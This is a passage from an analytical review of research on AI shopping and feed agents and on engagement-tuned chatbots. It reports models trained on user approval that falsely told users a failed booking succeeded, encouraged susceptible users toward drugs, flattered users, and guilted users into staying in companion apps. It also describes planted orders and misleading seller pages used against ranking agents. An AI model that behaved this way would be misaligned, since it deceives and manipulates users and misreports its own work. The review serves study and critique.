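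Newer models were better at simple comparisons. When one product was identical to the rest except for a slightly higher rating, GPT-4o failed to choose it 72% of the time, compared with about 15% for GPT-4.1. But updates can change a bias without removing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in its official release.

Sellers bear most of the harm. If two phone covers are equally good, the buyer loses nothing when the agent takes the one in the top row, but the other seller loses the sale. In Allouah and colleagues' test, the models never chose some brands of stapler. Human shoppers are biased too, but their tastes differ, which keeps more sellers in business. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, describe shopping through an agent as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another without fully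 knowing what the other wants. They present no new data but review early evidence that demand becomes more uniform when models choose. If millions of people use a few similar models, a small seller or creator could lose customers everywhere at once because of one quirk, and the next update could shift those customers again.

### Choosing posts

The test most like a feed used real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew 100 posts at random and had GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash pick ten. They used six instructions, ranging from "Rank these posts" to requests for informative, engaging or controversial ones. The models read only the posts' text, without authors' names or like counts.

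Another program scored how polarizing each post was, from 0 to 1. With the bare instruction, which stated no aim, the chosen posts scored 0.21 higher on average than the pool, a bigger gap than when the researchers asked for engaging posts (0.16) or informative ones (0.15), so a model without a stated aim is not neutral. But the score may partly measure whether a post is about the news. The average score was 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, almost the same as the share of posts about news and social concerns (45%, 78% and 82%). The models favored news posts over posts about daily life, so a user who mainly wants to hear from friends would need to say so.

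Instructions strongly affected how toxic the selected posts were. Claude's selections scored 0.14 higher for toxicity than the pool when it was asked for engaging posts and 0.10 lower when it was asked for informative ones. GPT-4o Mini's selections changed in the same direction but by much less. Users of engagement-based ranking have no such instruction to change.

On X, left-leaning authors wrote 18% of the posts in the pool and about 27% of those the models chose. The share from right-leaning authors fell from 43% to about 39%. Right-leaning authors still had the larger share, although Pagan and colleagues say that the models inverted the pool's political make-up. The models couldn't see who the authors were, so the tilt must come from what each group writes or how they write it, and hiding names wouldn't remove it. The tilt harms authors who lose readers because of their politics, and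 a public that relies on the same few models to choose what it reads.

### Why a short list is not a feed

These tests begin after the options have been found. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied the search that finds them, using the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. On one of the sites, a single brand made up nearly half of the first ten search results. An agent can't choose a small brand that the search didn't return, however fairly it judges the rest. Hou and colleagues searched again for features that were rare in the first results, and this brought in more brands. Their full system, which also filters reviews, took 34 seconds per request instead of 20.

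Benchmarks also don't measure how often models err in daily use. Tang and colleagues deliberately made the options similar in quality, because models rarely fail when one is clearly better. Most of these tests gave the agent no particular user to serve, and a user's stated wishes may reduce the influence of irrelevant cues. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position and prioritize price, the "Overall Pick" label had much less effect on the models' choices, although position still affected them.

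Pagan and colleagues didn't run an engagement-based ranker on the same posts, so their figures don't show which kind of system favours polarizing posts more. The audits of X compared its choices with a different baseline, the newest posts from followed accounts. A test of single choices also can't show what happens over months. A small bias might add up, or the user might notice it and correct the agent.

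### Inventions that return as data

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated recommenders that learn from the results of their own recommendations, to test the effects of repetition. In one design, GPT-4o writes a profile of each user from the items in their history. In a test on 5,400 people whose film ratings came with their real age, gender and occupation, GPT-4o got the occupation wrong for 93%, the age group for 74% and the gender for 25%. It labelled many of them film critics, an occupation that doesn't appear in the data.

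Such a guess can come to look like a fact. Suppose a retired nurse has rated a few old classics and her profile labels her a critic. The recommender offers her obscure art films, and she watches one because it is there. The next round of training then counts that film as evidence for the profile, even though she didn't watch it out of a taste for art films.

In another design, the language model names the items to recommend, and some of them don't exist. Park and colleagues couldn't match 4% of the recommended films, 7% of the books and 13% of the local businesses to anything in the catalogue.

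They then ran the designs for five rounds. In each round, the simulated users consumed everything the system recommended, and the system trained on the result. The errors persisted, and in the design that names items directly, the system's representations of two groups of users moved apart, from a distance of 3.73 to 9.29. A conventional recommender called LightGCN showed little or no such trend. The distance has no natural unit, and the two groups liked nearly the same genres, so this is not polarization in the ordinary sense. Recall is easier to interpret. It is the share of the items people actually went on to choose that the system recommended, and it fell by up to 6% over the five rounds.

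When Park and colleagues replaced half of the recommended items with ones the users had actually chosen, recall rose by 24% over the five rounds. For 86% to 92% of users, the past item that the model weighted most heavily when choosing the next one was an item the system had inserted earlier. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the system bases its recommendations on its own earlier output. But the share fell to between 45% and 65% when half the new items were the users' own choices, which is roughly what one would expect if the model favours recent items, whether the system or the user chose them.

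A model that misdescribes users harms those users first, especially if it relies on stereotypes. Small creators may suffer too, because the designs in which GPT-4o wrote profiles or generated extra training data recommended more popular items than people had chosen for themselves. Engagement-based recommenders also favour popular items and can make their own predictions come true, but they don't invent a user's occupation or recommend films that don't exist, as language models can.

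Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B also made up occupations, such as "film enthusiast". The design that names items directly ran on OPT-6.7B, an open model from 2022, so its rate of non-existent items is weak evidence about current systems. In principle, a preference record that the user can read gives an agent better protection, because the nurse could delete "film critic". But she would have to look at the record first, and most participants in the *Pilot* study expected to do that only every week or two.

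### Sellers who write for the agent

Website owners have long tailored their pages to rank well in search engines. Some now tailor them to language models too, a practice known as generative engine optimization. It can be harmless, as when a seller states a product's size clearly. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when sellers use it to hide a product's flaws.

Researchers collected 600 shopping requests for products such as baby monitors and office chairs, each with a shortlist and web pages about the products. They picked products that suited the request less well than the best one, and many of these broke one of the user's firm requirements. For each product, they rewrote one page that the seller would control to make the product seem better suited or better supported than it was, and left the other pages truthful. For comparison, they wrote a truthful page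 with the same layout and about the same length.

The table shows how often the flawed product reached the model's top three, averaged over eight realistic kinds of misleading page.

| Model | Honest page | Misleading page | Misleading page, with the best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8% | 78% | 39% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 13% | 91% | 73% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger and newer model, was the most robust, but its rate still rose from 5% to 73%. Evidently, someone can mislead one of these models without controlling most of its input.

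The best products usually stayed on the list. With Gemma, at least one of them was in the top three 68% of the time, down from 71%. But the product in first place broke a firm requirement 76% of the time, up from 17%. Someone who compares three suggestions therefore has a fair chance of choosing a suitable product, but an agent that buys the first one will usually buy something that breaks a requirement. Honest sellers also lose, because a competitor can take their place without offering a better product.

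The best defence was to make the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before it ranked the products. Asking it only to give reasons and cite its sources did not reliably help, and with Qwen it made the problem worse. This makes it less likely that users could protect themselves by asking an agent why it chose something, since the answer may cite a real but misleading source.

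Fake reviews work in a similar way. Hou and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the text in JD and Taobao reviews concerned anything specific about the product. Adding more empty praise was enough to raise products that the models had ranked last. False claims about specific features also raised a product's rank. GPT-5.5 moved a product up 13 places when a fifth of its reviews contained such a claim, and 40 places when all of them did.

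Their defence reduces the reviews to claims about particular features and counts each claim once, however many reviewers repeat it. This cut the rise from 40 places to 14. The defence doesn't check whether claims are true, so a single lie still has some effect. It also discards honest agreement, so if 200 buyers report that a chair broke, the model gets the same input as if one had.

Prompt injection differs from misleading evidence because the planted text gives the model an order. The user's request and the pages reach the model as one stream of text, and only its training leads it to treat the pages as information rather than instructions. Tang and colleagues tested such orders by placing them in weaker options. In the shopping task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 40.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose slightly. In the task with research papers, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from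 93% to 79%, a larger drop than its predecessor's. Newer models may resist planted orders better in some settings, but not reliably.

In Wen and colleagues' tests, telling a model to ignore orders in its sources lowered the success of misleading pages by only about two percentage points at most, since most of the pages contained no orders. Lazar and colleagues reply that the threat is not clearly worse than with today's feeds. These tests neither confirm nor refute that, because the models could only choose and couldn't send messages or spend money. People manipulate engagement-based rankers through behaviour, for example by writing posts designed to attract replies, because these rankers don't follow instructions in a post.

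### Advice that leans one way

A model can mislead its user even if everything it reads is honest. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, studied how six models respond when someone asks for help with a question that has no agreed answer. Their 220 questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, manners, software and how far to trust AI. To separate the model's view from the user's, they proceeded as follows:

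1. They made the model choose between two opposing answers, six times. The answer it chose more often counted as the model's side.
2. In new conversations, a user said they were leaning towards one of the answers and asked for help thinking it through. Other conversations were identical except that the user leaned the other way.
3. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant that it favoured the model's side.
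4. The average of the scores for the two kinds of user measured the model's influence. Half the difference between them measured the user's.

For example, Claude Sonnet 5 preferred that a small team keep its code in one repository instead of several. Its reply to a user who agreed scored +2.0, and its reply to one who disagreed scored +2.5. The model's influence is the average, 2.25, and the user's is half the difference, −0.25, so both users got much the same advice. If the scores had been +3 and −3, the model's influence would have been 0 and the user's 3.

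On public policy, the models differed widely:

| Model | Influence of the model's side | Influence of the user's leaning | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Grok's responses opposed governments cancelling student debt, whichever side the user was on. Responses from Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported the user's existing view, which can make people more confident in it without exposing them to objections. Across the five subjects, responses favoured the model's own side most strongly on moral dilemmas and least on public policy.

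Across all the questions, 46% of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly when the user disagreed with the model's side, compared with 16% when the user agreed. This slant was often hard to see, because in 85% of the replies that criticized the user's position, the model never mentioned having a view. All six models argued either answer at nearly full strength when asked to, so they were able to keep their own side from affecting their replies. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from training.

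They also found traces of each model's side in the internal activity of the three open models. A "side" here means only what a model chooses under pressure, which needn't be anything like a belief. On policy questions, a simple classifier that read Ministral's internal activity identified its side 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies followed the user almost completely. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice of two of the three models.

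A model can be right to push back. The supposedly contested questions included whether to stand in the aisle while a plane is still taxiing and whether an executive should use a competitor's confidential information, and a good friend would object to both. A slant wrongs users when they cannot notice it, and if millions of people consult the same model, it could narrow the range of opinion across a society. An engagement-based recommender has no answer of its own about student debt, although its weights can favour one side's posts. Pradhan and colleagues tested no earlier versions of the six models, so their results don't show whether the models' slant is growing or shrinking.

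Pradhan and colleagues tested models in conversations and did not test them on feeds. If the same leaning affects which posts an agent picks, a user who asks for the best arguments on both sides might get strong ones for one side and weak ones for the other, and might not suspect it because the agent gives no verdict. Pradhan and colleagues want models to disclose when their own position shapes their advice. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 42% of its critical replies, so disclosure is possible, but it may not be enough. Research they cite on models that flatter their users found that warnings changed what people thought of the system without reliably reducing its influence on them.

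## Chatbots and companions rewarded for engagement

Some companies have tuned chatbots with much the same signals used to rank feeds, such as whether people stay, come back or press a thumbs-up button. The best-documented result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Pradhan and colleagues found that several current models mostly support whichever view a user expresses on a policy question. Rewarding approval can strengthen that tendency.

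### How a longer conversation becomes a reward

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the companion app Chai lengthened its users' conversations. Most of them worked for the company behind the app. Their method had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had produced bland replies.
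2. They labelled millions of past replies automatically. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least two more messages.
3. They trained a second, much smaller model to predict that label from the recent conversation.
4. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

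If a user leaves after ten exchanges, the chatbot's first eight replies count as successes and the last two as failures, whatever they contained. A reply that bored the user gets the same label as one that settled the matter. Suppose a student writes at midnight that she is dreading an exam. To use invented figures, a draft telling her to get some sleep might have a 30% chance of drawing two more messages, and a draft asking what frightens her most might have an 80% chance. Chai's rule is to send the draft with the higher chance, so the app sends the question, although nobody at the company wanted her to stay up.

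In live tests on the app, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. Choosing among 16 drafts instead of four added nearly 14% but required more computation.

A company can do better still if it knows the individual user. On *Rushes* (2026), a dataset of the choices people make as a story unfolds, a simple model with access to each person's history predicted those choices better than leading language models did. Its creators warn that such methods could serve addictive design, and their licence forbids malicious use, though it has no effect on a company with its own records.

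### Singling out the people who reward flattery

Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, whereas Chai's method only picked among its drafts. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model might learn from its users' approval. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on simulated users played by another language model, which gave thumbs up or down. After each round, they trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the ones users had approved of and fewer like the others.

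Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to return to drugs or violence, because they approved of encouragement.

Most real people would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues ran the second setting again with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the rest sound advice.

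A model can earn more approval by treating even a few users differently. Suppose that, of 100 users, 98 approve only of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement. Honest advice for everyone earns 98 thumbs up, and encouragement for everyone earns two. A model that can tell the users apart and give each what they approve of earns all 100. The model could tell the simulated users apart because they came with short descriptions of their characters. A real chatbot could get similar clues from its memory of earlier conversations. Using paid raters reduces this risk, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

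The obvious remedies worked poorly. The harmful behaviour barely declined even when standard safety data made up three quarters of the training mix. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk people out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they showed no difference between the chatbot and the original model. An auditor who sampled ordinary conversations would probably have approved the chatbot.

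Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward manipulation. Their experiment shows that this incentive can produce manipulation in small models. How often that happens in practice depends on how many real users reward bad advice and how much weight a developer gives to their ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

A milder form of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

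OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and well liked, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model much as a platform's weights shape a feed. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

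Several expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. It released the model because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

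This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't prove that the ratings were the cause, because several things changed at once. The failure of the user trial is better evidence. A trial that measures whether people like a model can't detect flattery, because people like being flattered. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written specification had a whole section against sycophancy. That section did not prevent the training from rewarding sycophancy.

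OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block one.

### Models that compete for an audience

Advertisers, campaigns and influencers can also train models on their audience's approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this for product pitches, election statements and social media posts about the news. A model wrote competing messages for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages, and in one version also on the audience's comments. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and told both to stay truthful.

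The trained models won more often. In the social media task, Qwen beat its untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons, which El and Zou report as a 7.5% gain in engagement. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm, and the table shows the share it flagged before and after training with comments.

| Task and harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
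| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten figures rose, although nobody had rewarded dishonesty. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the number of deaths in a bombing from 78 to 80.

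The best-known figure from this research is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, which was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter. In their abstract, El and Zou also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. In the run that produced the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

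Real people judged only the sales pitches, and they preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. For elections and social media, the results show only what appeals to a language model playing a person. The results suggest that competing for approval tends to make messages somewhat less honest, though the size of the effect varies a good deal between models and tasks.

### What companion apps do when people leave

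A person who says goodbye to a chatbot has clearly stated a preference to stop talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond to goodbyes. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

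PolyBuzz gave such replies 59% of the time and Talkie 57%, followed by Replika at 31%, Character.ai at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation and had no advertising or paid extras.

The audit can't show why the apps behave this way. Their makers may have trained the models for retention or written the behaviour into the characters' instructions, or the models may have learned it from fiction, where lovers often struggle to part. Chai had selected its chatbot's replies to prolong conversations, yet two years later it had the lowest rate of such tactics among the five apps that used them. Selecting replies for engagement therefore needn't make a chatbot discourage users from leaving.

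De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effects on people. After chatting with an AI companion for 15 minutes, 1,161 participants said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app, 0 to 100 |
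|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and 43% of people answered politely. A system that counts messages would record all of these responses as engagement.

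General-purpose assistants can also steer people in ways that don't serve them. According to *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026), a 2025 benchmark called DarkBench found at least one manipulative pattern in 48% of responses from 14 language models. That figure covers many kinds of behaviour, so it isn't comparable with the results for goodbyes.

### Agreement and judgement

Flattery is harder to notice than a chatbot's attempts to keep a user from leaving. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. They included 2,000 posts by people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong, and who the forum had decided were. The models sided with these posters 51% of the time. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, according to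 the version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The human answers came largely from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who may well be harsher than a person's friends.

Models often flatter in neutral, academic-sounding language. In one example from Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

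Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight exchanges with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On 7-point scales, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these effects.

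In the published version, participants found both kinds of model equally objective, according to Stanford University. The Decoder reports that the effect was just as strong when participants knew that an AI had written the reply, and when its tone was machine-like. Changing the model seems more promising than warning the user, because the researchers found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

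These experiments measured what people said they would do after one conversation. When participants discussed their own conflicts, nobody heard the other side. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

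People who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a scale from 1 to 7. They spent as much time with other people as before, but their preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the AI fell by about a third of a point. The drop in satisfaction went with a narrowing gap between how well the AI and other people seemed to understand them, so the researchers suggest that the sycophantic AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. The difference in satisfaction is small and the measure was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. Participants didn't tire of the flattery over the three weeks, and their sense of being understood grew faster than the neutral group's.

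In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand people best. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

This result complicates the idea of giving everyone an agent that serves their stated wishes. Such an agent could still flatter its user, even with no advertising and under the user's full control, because the user prefers flattery. People may reject flattery on reflection, but to find out, an agent would have to ask directly, for example whether its user wants to be told when they seem to be in the wrong.

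### Loneliness and companionship

Many people turn to chatbots because they help. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys finding that 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults use them for personal support, and that many young people find it easier to discuss their mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it their own, in which companions relieved loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. Other studies have found similar short-term benefits, and some report that chatbots helped prevent suicides.

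*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a ChatGPT trial run jointly by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

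Loneliness fell very slightly over the four-week trial, and so did time spent with other people. Neither change is strong evidence about the effects of chatbots, because every group used one and the season or a holiday could have had the same effect. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more.

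The comparison between voices is more reliable, because the researchers assigned them at random. People used the expressive voice longest, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. For the same amount of use, its users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. That counts against the assumption that whatever makes a chatbot engaging also makes it harmful. But adjusting for time spent makes the voice look somewhat better than it should, because the voice was one reason people spent longer, and longer use went with worse outcomes.

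Most participants had never used a companion app, and the average session lasted about five minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about someone who talks to the same character for hours every night, the case that worries people most. It also didn't compare a chatbot trained for engagement with one trained for something else.

### Advertising and hidden sales goals

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. The company said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the model wrote. It also said it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Meta, by contrast, began using people's conversations with its AI assistant in December 2025 as another behavioural signal for selecting the advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram.

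A payment that changes an assistant's advice is a greater danger than a labelled advertisement beside the answer, which leaves the answer unchanged. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested a similar case, in which a customer-service assistant's operator has secretly told it what to sell. They first asked each of 15 models to choose between two options in 540 everyday situations, with no sales goal. They then told each model to promote the option it had not chosen. A model that changed its advice was therefore following the operator rather than its own earlier recommendation.

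In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight could take either a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. When given no goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it wrote that the customer should take it because money was so tight.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the operator's choice. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that did so rose from 14% without a goal to 54% with one, and to 69% when the instructions offered points for success and told the model to consider the customer's wants and fears. Twelve models used a customer's distress or lack of money as an argument for the sale. Among the open models, such exploitation rose by 10.4 percentage points more when customers admitted money trouble than when they said money was no problem.

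OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the operator's choice in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever instructions it was given. Developers can evidently build a model that refuses to work against the customer, although the two older OpenAI models in the test complied with the operator. This does not settle whether companies will sell such a model to businesses that want one that complies.

Customers have trouble protecting themselves. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an adviser with a hidden objective raised the odds of participants choosing the worse option at least fivefold, yet participants still found the adviser helpful. Outside auditors do better, but not well enough. Software that Jiang and colleagues trained recognized exploitative replies with 79% accuracy. But when the operator told the assistant to hide its goal, the software did little better than chance at telling whether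 a sales push came from an operator's goal. It did better only if the researchers had also trained it on other styles of instruction. An inspector with a right to see the operator's instructions wouldn't have to infer the goal from the assistant's replies.

### Lawsuits and rules

American law protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, but this is a weaker defence for a companion company, whose own software writes the words. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including those about the app's design. Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026,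 so no jury decided whether the design had contributed to the death. The parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, brought a similar case against OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company designed GPT-4o in ways that fostered dependence.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell people that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it is human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against rewards designed to keep users engaged, so the law does not stop a company from training its chatbot to prolong conversations.

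The reminder would do little about manipulative goodbyes. In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A rule requiring chatbots to accept a clear goodbye would address the problem more directly, and regulators could check compliance by repeating the audit of the six apps.

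### Whether people return for real help

Companies can answer much of this criticism by blaming short-term measures. On this view, people eventually abandon a chatbot that wastes their time, so optimizing for retention over months will end up rewarding real help. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback fits that explanation, and platforms have found in experiments with feeds that using signals of quality can raise retention.

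Chai's results give it some support. Irvine and colleagues trained one reward model to predict whether the conversation would continue, another to predict whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one, and a third to predict both. They compared chatbots using each reward model with the unmodified chatbot over 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
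|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding acceptable replies hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much as rewarding length did. Rewarding both raised retention slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. A company that cared only about keeping its users would therefore have a reason not to aim for long conversations. The experiments on goodbyes partly support this, since the replies that sounded needy or coercive made people want to quit.

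But the most effective goodbye, which hinted at something more, didn't raise people's intention to quit, so a company that watched retention would have no reason to remove it. Retention is even less likely to reveal sycophancy as a problem. Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to return to the model that flattered them, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants still found the flattering model more helpful after three weeks. A user who accepts a reply without asking for another may have received good advice or just what they hoped to hear.

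Retention therefore seems to fall when people notice manipulation and resent it, but to hold steady or rise when they don't notice it. Thirty days may be too short to see people turn against a flattering chatbot, and a much longer study could still support the companies' position. It would have to track what happens outside the app, such as whether people made up after a quarrel or saw more of their friends, because retention figures don't distinguish users who come back every night for good advice from those who come back for praise.

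## Ways to anticipate effects on society before deployment

Millions of people may already rely on a chatbot by the time researchers can measure whether its users see less of their friends. To look for such effects earlier, philosophers reason from what a technology can do, evaluators test it in stages, and social scientists build simulated societies. European law also requires large platforms to document their risks.

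### Reasoning from what is new

In 2024, Lazar tried to anticipate how language-model agents would change society within five to ten years. He asked what the technology can do that nothing before it could, which social roles it could fill as a result, and how each role would change the relationships around it. The new abilities he identified included handling moral concepts, using software tools and acting for long stretches without supervision. He expected companions to become widespread first, then attention guardians, and finally universal intermediaries. He argued that critics of generative AI had overlooked these changes, with one camp focused on the familiar faults of digital capitalism, such as exploited workers and copied art, and the other on the fear that later systems would wipe out humanity.

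| Role | What Lazar expected in 2024 | The position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | This role would spread first | Wide use, several lawsuits and a Californian law |
| Attention guardian | Big platforms would block it, so open networks would benefit first | Prototypes and small products, mostly on Bluesky |
| Universal intermediary | Not feasible while prompt injection remained unsolved | Millions of people use general-purpose agents daily, and prompt injection still works on some leading models |

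Lazar was right about companions and open networks, but general-purpose agents have spread faster than attention guardians. This is probably partly because businesses pay for agents that do office work, while most people expect a feed to be free. Lazar also assumed that a serious security flaw would hold agents back, but companies released them without fixing it.

Lazar's account of AI companions dealt better with ownership than with training. He imagined a billionaire buying the company behind a companion and using the companion to nudge users towards conservative views. The best-documented fault since then is flattery, which can come from training on users' approval without anybody intending it. Lazar mentioned Chai's research on longer conversations only in a footnote.

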